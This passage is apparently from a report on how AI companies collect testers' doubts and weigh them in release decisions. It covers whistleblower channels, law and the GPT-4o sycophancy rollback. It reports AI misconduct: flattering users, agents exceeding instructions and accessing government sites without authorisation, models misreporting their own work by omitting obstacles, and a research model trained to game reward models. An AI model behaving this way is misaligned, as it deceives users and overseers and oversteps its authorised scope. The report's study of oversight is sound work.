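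NASA's independence is harder to copy, because even a fair compliance team works for the same chief executive as the product team.

Boeing's experience suggests that having a reporting channel isn't enough to make staff trust it. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress ordered an expert panel to review the company's safety culture. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and reported in February 2024. Boeing had a reporting system called Speak Up and a policy against retaliation, but interviewees, including some managers and lead engineers, doubted that the company's systems would keep communication open and protect them from retaliation. The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture, so executives would have been a poor source on whether Speak Up worked.

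After a panel blew out of a Boeing plane in mid-flight in January 2024, the company urged staff to report concerns. It said that reports through its Speak Up channel rose by more than 500% in the first two months of that year compared with a year earlier. The aircraft can't have become six times worse in a year, so many of those concerns had probably gone unreported before. Some of the rise may have come from duplicates and people looking harder for problems.

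In the largest study of corporate hotlines, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other firms. They found that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. This is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company. It doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less.

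Stubben and Welch also found that managers were about 48% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Accepting second-hand reports helps protect anonymity too. If the hotline takes reports from people who only heard about a defect, the vice-president can't assume that the reporter is one of the two testers who write to customers, because one of them might have told a friend in accounts who then reported it.

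### The case against anonymity

Anonymous reporters are hard to question because only about a third of them log back in after filing, according to NAVEX's yearly figures. NAVEX's clients also substantiate roughly half of named reports but only about a third of anonymous ones. Some of the unsubstantiated anonymous reports are false, and some are true but couldn't be checked because the reporter never came back.

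Unfounded reports are less of a problem in model testing than elsewhere. An accusation of bullying can take weeks to investigate and may damage an innocent person, but staff can often check a claim about a model by running a few prompts. Suppose a hotline receives 60 anonymous reports, each takes two hours to check, and 20 turn out to be right. The company spends six hours for each real defect it finds, which is little time if nobody would have reported the defect by name.

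Judgements are harder to check. If someone writes that the model "feels biased against conservatives" and gives no example, the receiver can't tell whether the reporter saw fifty slanted answers or one joke they disliked. The form should ask for a prompt that would show the problem and the same prompt with the political sides reversed.

James Detert and Ethan Burris argued in 2016 that offering anonymity leads employees to think that speaking openly is dangerous, and that managers may respond to an anonymous complaint by hunting for its author. The first objection is fair if the company presents the hotline as the normal way to criticise a model, but it is weaker where staff already think openness is dangerous. To address the second, a company can forbid attempts to identify a reporter and punish those attempts as seriously as retaliation.

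A company can also use the share of anonymous reports to measure trust. If 70% of reports about an executive's feature are anonymous but only 10% of crash reports are, staff evidently consider it riskier to report on the feature. If the anonymous share falls over two years while the total number of reports stays steady, people may be growing more willing to sign their names.

Some whistleblower advocates warn people against using internal channels at all. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. About 75% of people whose cases succeeded had gone to their employer first, and so had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so comparing them doesn't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. An employer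 can also hardly punish someone for a report it never heard about, and the cases concern fraud rather than bugs. But the figures still show why an internal channel needs strong protection for reporters' names.

### Holding a report until a second person files one

In an escrow, a third party holds something until a condition is met. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in 2012 that people could use an escrow for accusations they were afraid to make alone. The nonprofit Callisto built one for reporting sexual assault at universities. A student can choose to have her report sent only if somebody else names the same person.

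An example with two testers shows why this helps. Suppose both have noticed the same defect. In the filing rule from earlier, a fix is worth 20 to each of them, being truthful is worth 3, and one report raises the chance of a fix by 0.2. Reporting is therefore worth 0.2 × 20 + 3 = 7. The damage to a tester's reputation is 8 if she alone reports and 4 if both do, so neither will report first, even though each would report if the other did.

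Now the company adds an escrow. If only one tester files, her report stays sealed and she loses nothing. If both file, the escrow releases their reports together, and each tester gains at least 7 and loses 4. Filing can't leave either of them worse off than staying silent, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

The escrow fails when only one person has seen the defect. The table shows the chance that a company with ten independent testers hears about a defect, assuming that 10% of those who notice it would report it by name and 60% would report it through either kind of anonymous channel.

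| Channel | Common defect: each tester has a 50% chance of noticing it | Rare defect: each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Named reports | 40% | 5% |
| Escrow that needs two reports | 85% | 3% |
| Anonymous hotline that passes on every report | 97% | 26% |

For the rare defect, the escrow does slightly worse than asking people to sign their names. The company would hear about the rare defect 7% of the time with the escrow and 26% with the hotline, even if 90% of witnesses filed through the escrow and still only 60% through the hotline.

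The escrow also has practical problems. Somebody has to decide whether "it mentioned my sister" and "memory leaks between chats" describe the same defect, and keyword-matching software will probably miss the connection. A second report may arrive after the launch. A vice-president who wants to know whether anyone has complained can file a fake report and see whether it matches another. And if an employee runs the escrow, the company will have trouble claiming afterwards that it didn't know about a danger recorded in its own sealed files.

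An outside operator can deal with some of this by reading the sealed reports and sending matches only to a neutral receiver. Each reporter can also set a date, such as two days before launch, when her report goes forward even without a match. Reports of serious harm should skip the escrow.

Escrow therefore suits a narrow set of defects, those that a single report can't prove. If a tester thinks the model's jokes are slightly unfair to one party, her colleagues can dismiss her as oversensitive, but this is much harder when a second person independently thinks the same. If she can show that the model leaks private details, her report is enough to prove it, and waiting for a second one achieves nothing.

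### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the channel covers any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and violations of the law's transparency rules. The company must give the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in the report.

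SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. As Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" have the right to report such a risk when nobody has broken the law, and it isn't clear which employees qualify. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them as red teamers.

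The institute also found that, as worded, the anonymous channel is open to an employee who reports in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who sincerely misreads an ambiguous test result could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished her.

A retaliation case under SB 53 favours the employee in one respect. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her even without the report. The fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but she can also sue for damages.

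Large developers must also give a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. California's Attorney General must start publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries should give the public its first official view of how often people use the state's external reporting channel.

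The European Union has set up a reporting channel outside the companies. Its AI Office launched an online tool at the end of November 2025 that lets employees, contractors, shareholders and managers report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

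From 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the eight months between the tool's launch and that date, confidentiality was the main protection for people who used it. The directive also requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. Each country decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified gets the same protection as anyone else who reports.

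**The US federal bill**, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still a proposal in August 2026. Six senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health, education, labour and pensions committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, two of those senators offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). A separate discussion draft has its own section on retaliation (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

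The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That threshold is much lower than 50 deaths. Reports to a supervisor would count, whereas the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't protect people who report only inside their company. An employee who won her case would get double back pay.

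In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but point out a serious weakness: it covers a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it, and it doesn't define an appropriate response. Suppose a tester reports a danger, her manager schedules a meeting about it, and the company fires her later that week. The company could argue that the meeting was an appropriate response, so the law never protected her. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, who may find dangers in a company's model without working there, and to name equity explicitly, because courts haven't settled what happens to unvested shares.

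### What AI companies have published

OpenAI has published the fullest policy. It introduced its hotline in April 2024, published a three-page policy that October, and replaced that policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. The new version has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as a model "producing unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm". The Compliance team reviews these reports with specialists and can pass them to senior leaders or to a committee of the board.

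The purpose of that review is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a formal investigation. If they are, Compliance can close the case even if the reporter still thinks the decision is wrong. That is reasonable for a question of judgement, but it means the hotline mostly helps with defects that decision-makers haven't heard about.

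AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version fully or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI counted the two-day and 30-day deadlines as improvements, though OpenAI lists both under misconduct and gives none for safety concerns. The policy also offers no appeal and doesn't mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide these in practice, but a tester couldn't tell from the policy.

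The policy's limit on disclosure matters after the October dismissals. In the accompanying statement, OpenAI (2026) said it protects raising concerns but forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A tester who wants to show an outside evaluator a failed conversation may not know whether that counts as raising a concern or revealing a trade secret.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI reported in December 2025 that anonymous reports go through NAVEX to the executive in charge of that policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him. The executive knows the subject well, but he may be reading complaints about decisions he helped make. In March, Anthropic (2026) posted a revised version that added more reporting channels and a way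 to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* reserves the anonymous channel for breaches of the scaling policy. For other safety concerns, it describes an emergency system for harmful uses and a general forum for suggesting improvements. An employee with a complaint about slanted jokes would probably use the forum, and how safe that felt would depend on who reads it.

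Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found parts of a policy at Google DeepMind and Meta. The code of conduct of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, covers Google DeepMind's staff. Meta's code refers to a whistleblowing policy, and the company runs an integrity line.

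A company that publishes its whistleblowing policy doesn't necessarily have a better one. In Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google averaged 4.9 out of ten, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, although only OpenAI had published a full policy. Meta got 2.2 and xAI 1.0. All eight companies in the analysis scored zero on appeals and on measuring whether their systems work. The scores predate the 2026 policies, but AIWI's *AI Companies*, which tracks six developers, likewise lists none that publishes outcomes. Outsiders therefore can't compare how many reports each hotline receives, how many it confirms or how often reporters face retaliation.

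### Where an embarrassing but lawful defect can go

Most awkward defects don't break any law or threaten anyone's life. The table applies the published rules to the four kinds of awkward defect introduced at the start. The entries are interpretations, since no court or company has ruled on these examples.

| Defect | SB 53's anonymous process | EU tool | OpenAI's hotline | Anthropic's anonymous channel |
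|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes that treat one party unfairly | No | Probably not | Yes, if the bias could cause harm | No |
| An executive's feature that reveals private matters | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Bad answers to users in distress, found just before launch | Almost never | Only if it breaches the AI Act | Yes | Probably not |
| A capability that should trigger costly safeguards | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic or the company breaks its published framework | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if the company isn't following its scaling policy |

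The fourth kind has the best coverage because lawmakers and companies designed these channels for severe risks. The first kind has the worst coverage, since even at OpenAI a tester has to decide whether an unfair joke "could cause harm", and a nervous tester may decide that it couldn't.

SB 53 lets any employee report a large developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk. But that provision wouldn't help an employee who knew her company had falsely announced that its staff had tested a model and found no political bias.

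A company can fill the gap without waiting for a law. It can state in its policy that the hotline accepts reports of any model behaviour that a tester would hesitate to report under her own name. She then doesn't have to prove that a defect is illegal or dangerous to report it. To keep the hotline usable, the receiver can send ordinary bugs to the normal tracker. The company should also extend its ban on retaliation to these reports, since the law mostly won't protect the people who make them.

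An auditor can find out which reports a hotline accepts by submitting one. With the agreement of one senior person outside the product team, she can use a private phone to report a slanted joke, then note how many days the reply takes and whether anyone asks a question that would identify her. She can then ask the product team whether they have heard about a complaint.

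## How to weigh testers' doubts in a release decision

The person who decides on a launch has to weigh testers' doubts against test scores, user trials and the launch date. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a launch that went ahead despite such doubts.

### Nine days in spring 2025

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

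The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off didn't name flattery as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. OpenAI launched it, mainly because users in the trial had liked the model.

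| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour isn't acceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a first, short statement |
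| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full account and calls the launch the wrong decision |

By then, many users had reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

By OpenAI's account, the company gave good metrics more weight than vague warnings when it decided to release the update. The account contains no evidence that testers hid what they thought. Nobody had clearly identified the defect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

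Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He argues that researchers tend to trust a measurement over a gut feeling because they spend their careers improving measurable scores. With so many measurements, they can also come to believe that the measurements cover everything important.

### What a vague warning is worth

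Suppose a company has released 200 updates, and ten of them (5%) had a serious behavioural defect. Its testers felt vaguely uneasy before six of those ten launches, and before 19 of the 190 launches that went well. They were therefore six times as likely to feel uneasy when an update was defective (60% against 10%). Of the 25 updates that made testers uneasy, six were defective, so the chance of a defect when testers feel uneasy is 24%.

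Delaying the launch has a certain cost, D. Launching has a 24% chance of causing harm, H. If the delay would let the company find and fix the defect, waiting is right when

0.24 × H > D

which means when the harm would cost more than about four times the delay. If a week's delay costs $2 million, the company should wait if a bad launch would cost more than about $8.3 million.

No company has 200 comparable updates to learn from, so the figure of six is a judgement. The table shows how much depends on it.

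| How much likelier unease is when the defect is real | Chance of a defect | Waiting is right if the harm exceeds the cost of delay by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 5% | 20 |
| 2 times | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 24% | 4.2 |
| 15 times | 44% | 2.3 |

A second uneasy tester would raise the chance from 24% to about 65%, but only if she reached her view independently. If she heard the first tester complain at lunch and then noticed the same thing, her unease raises the chance much less.

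A vague warning that is wrong three times out of four can still justify a delay, so the calculation doesn't depend on the maxim Lambert quotes from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". Most delays based on such warnings will look pointless afterwards, and a manager who judges testers by how often they were right will soon stop listening to them.

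The harm is harder to estimate than the delay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that seriously hurt one in 100,000 of them would have hurt 5,000 people. But OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. A company that lets the public download a model can't recall it, so it should need less evidence to delay a release.

Waiting also helps only if someone uses the time to look for the defect. If two more weeks of testing would find a real defect only half the time, the harm from releasing it must be about eight times the loss from delay, instead of four, to justify waiting.

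A short, targeted check is often better than either launching or waiting. Suppose there is a 24% chance of a real defect, fixing it would take two weeks, and launching with it would do as much harm as 42 days of delay. The expected loss from launching now is 0.24 × 42, or about 10 days, which is less than the 14 days lost to a precautionary two-week delay. But suppose two days of work on the testers' complaint would find the defect 70% of the time if it exists, and would raise no false alarms. The expected loss is then two days for the check, about 2.4 for fixing the defect if it is found, and about three for the harm if it is missed. The total is a little over seven days, less than for either alternative.

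OpenAI might have started such a check by asking the uneasy testers for the five conversations that bothered them most. It could then have compared the new version with the old one on a few dozen prompts in which the user is plainly wrong or wants approval for a reckless plan.

### Why users' approval doesn't rule out flattery

A favourable user trial is evidence against a defect only if users would have disliked the defect. Suppose testers suspect that an update flatters users, and users approve of 90% of sound updates and 95% of flattering ones. A favourable result would then raise the chance of a flattery problem from 24% to 25%. If testers instead suspected muddled answers, and users approved of only 30% of updates with that fault, the same result would cut the chance of the fault from 24% to about 9.5%.

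The same logic applies to automated tests. If a flattering model passes a mathematics test as easily as a sound model does, the test provides no evidence about flattery, even if it is one of a hundred such tests.

Experiments support the assumption that people like flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants who discussed personal conflicts with AI rated flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Users' behaviour suggests something similar. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that when OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected to losing GPT-4o that the company promised just over 24 hours later to bring it back. The protest doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, because some may have missed the model's warmth or what they were used to.

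The April trial was also weak because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings as one of its measures of success. If users reward agreeable answers, training makes the model more agreeable, and it then scores higher in the trial for the same reason.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to let more users test models and give feedback before release. That would help with many faults, but a larger trial of the same kind would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the flattery. In its full account three days later, OpenAI put more emphasis on expert testers.

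A company could change a trial to detect flattery by showing conversations to people who have no stake in them, with names removed and users' permission. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. For example, someone who asks whether to resign by text message may love an encouraging reply that a stranger can see is bad advice.

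### When managers hear a warning and carry on

Research on the deaf effect goes back at least to 2001, when Mark Keil and Daniel Robey wrote about auditors who reported that a software project was in trouble and then watched managers continue with it.

In later experiments, participants typically played a manager deciding whether to continue a project after somebody reported a serious problem. Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson found in 2006 that people were more willing to continue when the messenger seemed less credible. In 2014, with Jong Seok Lee, they also found that decision-makers took a warning more seriously when reporting problems was part of the messenger's job.

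In a 2016 study by Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur, managers found the same warning from an auditor more relevant when they saw her as a partner in making the project succeed than when they saw her as an opponent.

Most of these decisions are about imaginary projects, with no bonus or announcement at stake, so they show which way each factor pushes but not how much it matters before a real launch. They do suggest that a company should make presenting testers' doubts part of somebody's job. The customer support worker in the memory example has little standing with the vice-president. The vice-president is more likely to listen if the worker's report comes from a test lead whom the product team already knows for helping to fix things. But a lead who wants to stay welcome with the product team may start softening what she passes on.

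Demanding numbers can also lead decision-makers to dismiss a warning. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that the next morning would be too cold to launch Challenger. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission that he could not quantify his concerns when asked, though he knew that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data. Four Thiokol managers overrode the engineers, the launch went ahead, and all seven people aboard died.

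Contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers felt they had to prove that it wasn't. A company can state who has to prove what before a dispute begins. It might say that once two testers report unease, the product team has to show that it looked for the problem.

### Who should be able to stop a launch

Following the majority view is the easiest rule to apply, but it works poorly for subtle defects. Suppose each of ten independent testers has a 30% chance of feeling uneasy about a defective update and a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a sound one. If every uneasy tester objects, the results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to delay the release.

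| Objections needed | Defective updates delayed | Sound updates delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 97% | 40% |
| Two of ten | 85% | 9% |
| Six of ten | 5% | Almost none |

A majority vote would let through about 19 in 20 defective updates, because most testers don't notice a subtle fault. Every rule is less effective when testers are reluctant to speak. If only half of the uneasy testers speak up, the two-objection rule delays 46% of defective updates instead of 85%.

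**A veto for every tester** catches nearly every defective update but causes too many false alarms. If 5% of updates are defective, about 38 of every 43 delays would be unnecessary. Testers may also use a veto strategically, for instance to kill a feature they dislike or get more staff for their team. If each of ten testers had a 3% chance of strategically blocking any launch, about a quarter of launches would be blocked even if nobody made an honest mistake.

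Any worker on Toyota's assembly line can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem in time. This limits the disruption from false alarms. Similarly, a tester's veto could pause a launch for two working days while someone investigates. The tester should have to say what result would satisfy her, which makes it harder to use the veto to bargain for other things.

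**A veto for one named person** causes fewer false alarms and makes clear who is responsible. But that person bears all the social risk that a group would have shared, since everyone whose launch slips will know whom to blame. She may avoid using the veto, and her colleagues may keep quiet because stopping bad launches is her job. It helps if nobody who profits from the launch sets her pay. It also helps if she has used the veto at least once on something minor, because a veto that nobody has used in twenty launches may no longer be a real option.

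**Requiring a written answer to each objection** makes doubts harder to ignore without changing who makes the decision. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who had no part in the decision reviews it, and a senior manager replies in writing. The employee can appeal.

For a model launch, half a page is usually enough. It should quote the objection in the tester's own words, to guard against the kind of editing that Google's reviewers alleged over Bard. It should also state what the company would expect to see if the objection were right, and whether anyone has looked for it. In April 2025, an honest statement of what to expect would have been that users would probably like the model if it was flattering them, so the trial result would not have answered the testers' objection.

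Answering each objection in writing takes time, and after fifty answers managers may start pasting in the same paragraph. Lawyers may discourage frank answers, because a plaintiff could later use them to show that the company knew about a danger. A manager can also answer every objection carefully and still make the wrong decision.

**An independent body** is the only one of these arrangements that takes the final decision away from people who gain from the launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that governments should be able to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because companies have a financial incentive to have the best model on the market and a careful company may have reckless competitors. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 also asked it to keep the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight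 was in place (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

An outside body would add delay, would know the model less well, and might see only what the company shows it. It is also likely to get more blame for approving a harmful model than for holding up a good one, so it may be too cautious. Outside review would be hard to use for small updates, and OpenAI expected the April 2025 GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. A committee of the company's board is a compromise. In September 2024, OpenAI gave such a committee the power to delay releases, but its account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention the committee.

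For most launches, combining the less burdensome rules is probably best. Two uneasy testers would trigger a two-day pause and a written answer to their doubts, and then one named person outside the product team would decide whether to release. A single tester with a transcript of a serious failure should be enough to trigger the same process.

### OpenAI's delay in autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

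Staff concerns seem to have counted in this case, but the researchers had bad scores to point to, which the GPT-4o testers didn't. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a researcher's hunch prompted those evaluations.

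The timing also made it much easier for a researcher to argue for stopping a launch than it had been for a tester in April 2025. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

The delay still had drawbacks. OpenAI had planned the release for October, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He describes the launch as scrapped, though the company said it would keep building on the same underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, appeared on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned.

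The 6.2 models had the same kind of problem. In the highlights Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI says the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The company disclosed the weakness and released them anyway. So a decline in honest reporting doesn't automatically stop a launch, and outsiders can't tell how large a decline would stop one.

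These later releases reflect several of the promises OpenAI made in May 2025. OpenAI said it would explain known limitations when it announced updates, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included tests for emotional reliance, which the release process had lacked that spring. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that bad behaviour can now block a launch.

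The promised sycophancy tests are harder to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has sections on hallucination, deceiving users and simulated conversations about mental health, but no heading in its behaviour chapters mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another name.

OpenAI also promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. This is the promise that would have changed the outcome in April 2025. The GPT-6.1 Astra delay doesn't show whether OpenAI keeps it, because the metrics in that case were bad. An auditor could ask the company to name one launch since April 2025 that it delayed because testers were uneasy about a model with good scores.

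## How to check internal testing against outside evidence

Once a model is public, users, journalists and outside researchers find defects in it, and most of them can report what they find without offending a boss at the company. Comparing their findings with the company's records shows which of those defects staff had logged before the launch.

### Comparing logging rates

The auditor first lists every defect that outsiders documented in, say, the three months after a launch. Two people outside the product team then sort the defects into ordinary and awkward ones. Gemini's images of racially diverse Vikings, for example, would have counted as awkward. The two should finish sorting before anyone searches the bug tracker, because knowing that nobody logged a defect makes it tempting to call it awkward. Finally, somebody searches the tracker for reports of each defect dated before the launch.

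Suppose staff had logged 40 of 50 ordinary defects (80%) but only five of 20 awkward ones (25%). The 25% is a rough estimate because the sample is small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, compared with 66% to 90% for ordinary defects. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap could be as small as 30 points or as large as 70. The uncertainty is greater if eight of the awkward defects are versions of one political slant.

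The gap doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet. Testers who all lean the same way may not notice a slanted joke, and twenty engineers may never ask the model about divorce. To separate unseen defects from unsaid ones, an outside interviewer can show testers the unlogged defects, mixed with a few invented ones, and ask in confidence which they noticed before the launch. The results might look like this:

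| | Ordinary | Awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders found | 50 | 20 |
| Staff had logged | 40 | 5 |
| Staff noticed but didn't log | 2 | 9 |
| Nobody recalls noticing | 8 | 6 |
| Share noticed | 84% | 70% |
| Share of noticed defects that staff logged | 95% | 36% |

In this example, testers' failure to report awkward defects matters much more than their failure to notice them. If they had noticed awkward defects as often as ordinary ones but been no more willing to report them, they would have logged 30% of them instead of 25%. If they had noticed no more awkward defects but reported them as readily as ordinary ones, they would have logged 67%. The testers logged 36% of the awkward defects they noticed, but this overstates how candid each tester was, because a defect counts as logged if even one tester reports it. If three testers noticed each of these defects and decided independently whether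 to report it, each reported only about 14% of what she saw.

Outsiders' findings are a biased sample, though. Engineers fix many logged defects before the launch, so the public never finds them. If staff also logged ten awkward defects that engineers then fixed, their true logging rate was 15 out of 30, twice the rate calculated from the comparison. Millions of users will also find faults too rare for twenty testers to encounter, and journalists look harder for political slant than for broken tables. The company can avoid most of this bias by giving a few outside testers the same version as its staff, at the same time and for the same number of hours. That costs more than reading complaints, but the company learns of the problem before the launch.

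### Planting a known defect

In the early 1970s, the IBM computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed estimating how many bugs a program contained by adding some on purpose. If testers find eight of ten planted bugs and 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real bugs, so the program started with about 50. This works only if the planted bugs are as easy to find and report as the real ones. Suppose staff report only two of ten planted defects that are awkward to raise, along with five real ones. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of 25 real defects of this kind, 20 of them unreported.

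Session logs can also show exactly which testers of an AI model encountered a planted defect. To find out whether staff report political bias evenly, a company could give 30 testers a version that declines to joke about the left's leader, and another 30 a version that declines to joke about the right's. Suppose 15 testers in one group report the refusal and five in the other do. People may be quicker to spot unfairness to their own side, so the company would still need to ask testers in confidence whether they noticed it. If 20 in the first group noticed and 18 in the second, the reporting rates among those who noticed are 75% and 28%, and nearly all of the difference in reports comes from testers who noticed the refusal but didn't report it.

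The closest published exercise tested whether people could find a flaw in a model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. It tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, didn't. Finding the flaw was the teams' whole job and would have earned them credit, so the exercise didn't test whether an employee would report a flaw in a vice-president's feature.

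Planting defects means deceiving staff, at least about the details. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy emailed employees about a fake $650 holiday bonus to test whether they would fall for a scam, and later apologised. A tester who worries about reporting a fault, then learns that her boss planted it, may feel just as badly treated.

Besides warning testers in advance, the company should tell them afterwards which defects it planted. Managers should see only group results, because testers who could be punished for missing a planted defect would have one more thing to fear. The defects shouldn't be cruel. A joke that treats one party unfairly is probably acceptable, but racial abuse aimed at the tester isn't. One named person outside the product team should keep the list of planted defects and check that they are all gone before launch.

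Because the warning makes awkward defects easier to report, the reporting rate during such an exercise is probably higher than the usual one.

### Automated tests of political bias

An automated test finds a slant without anybody having to complain about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in autumn 2025.

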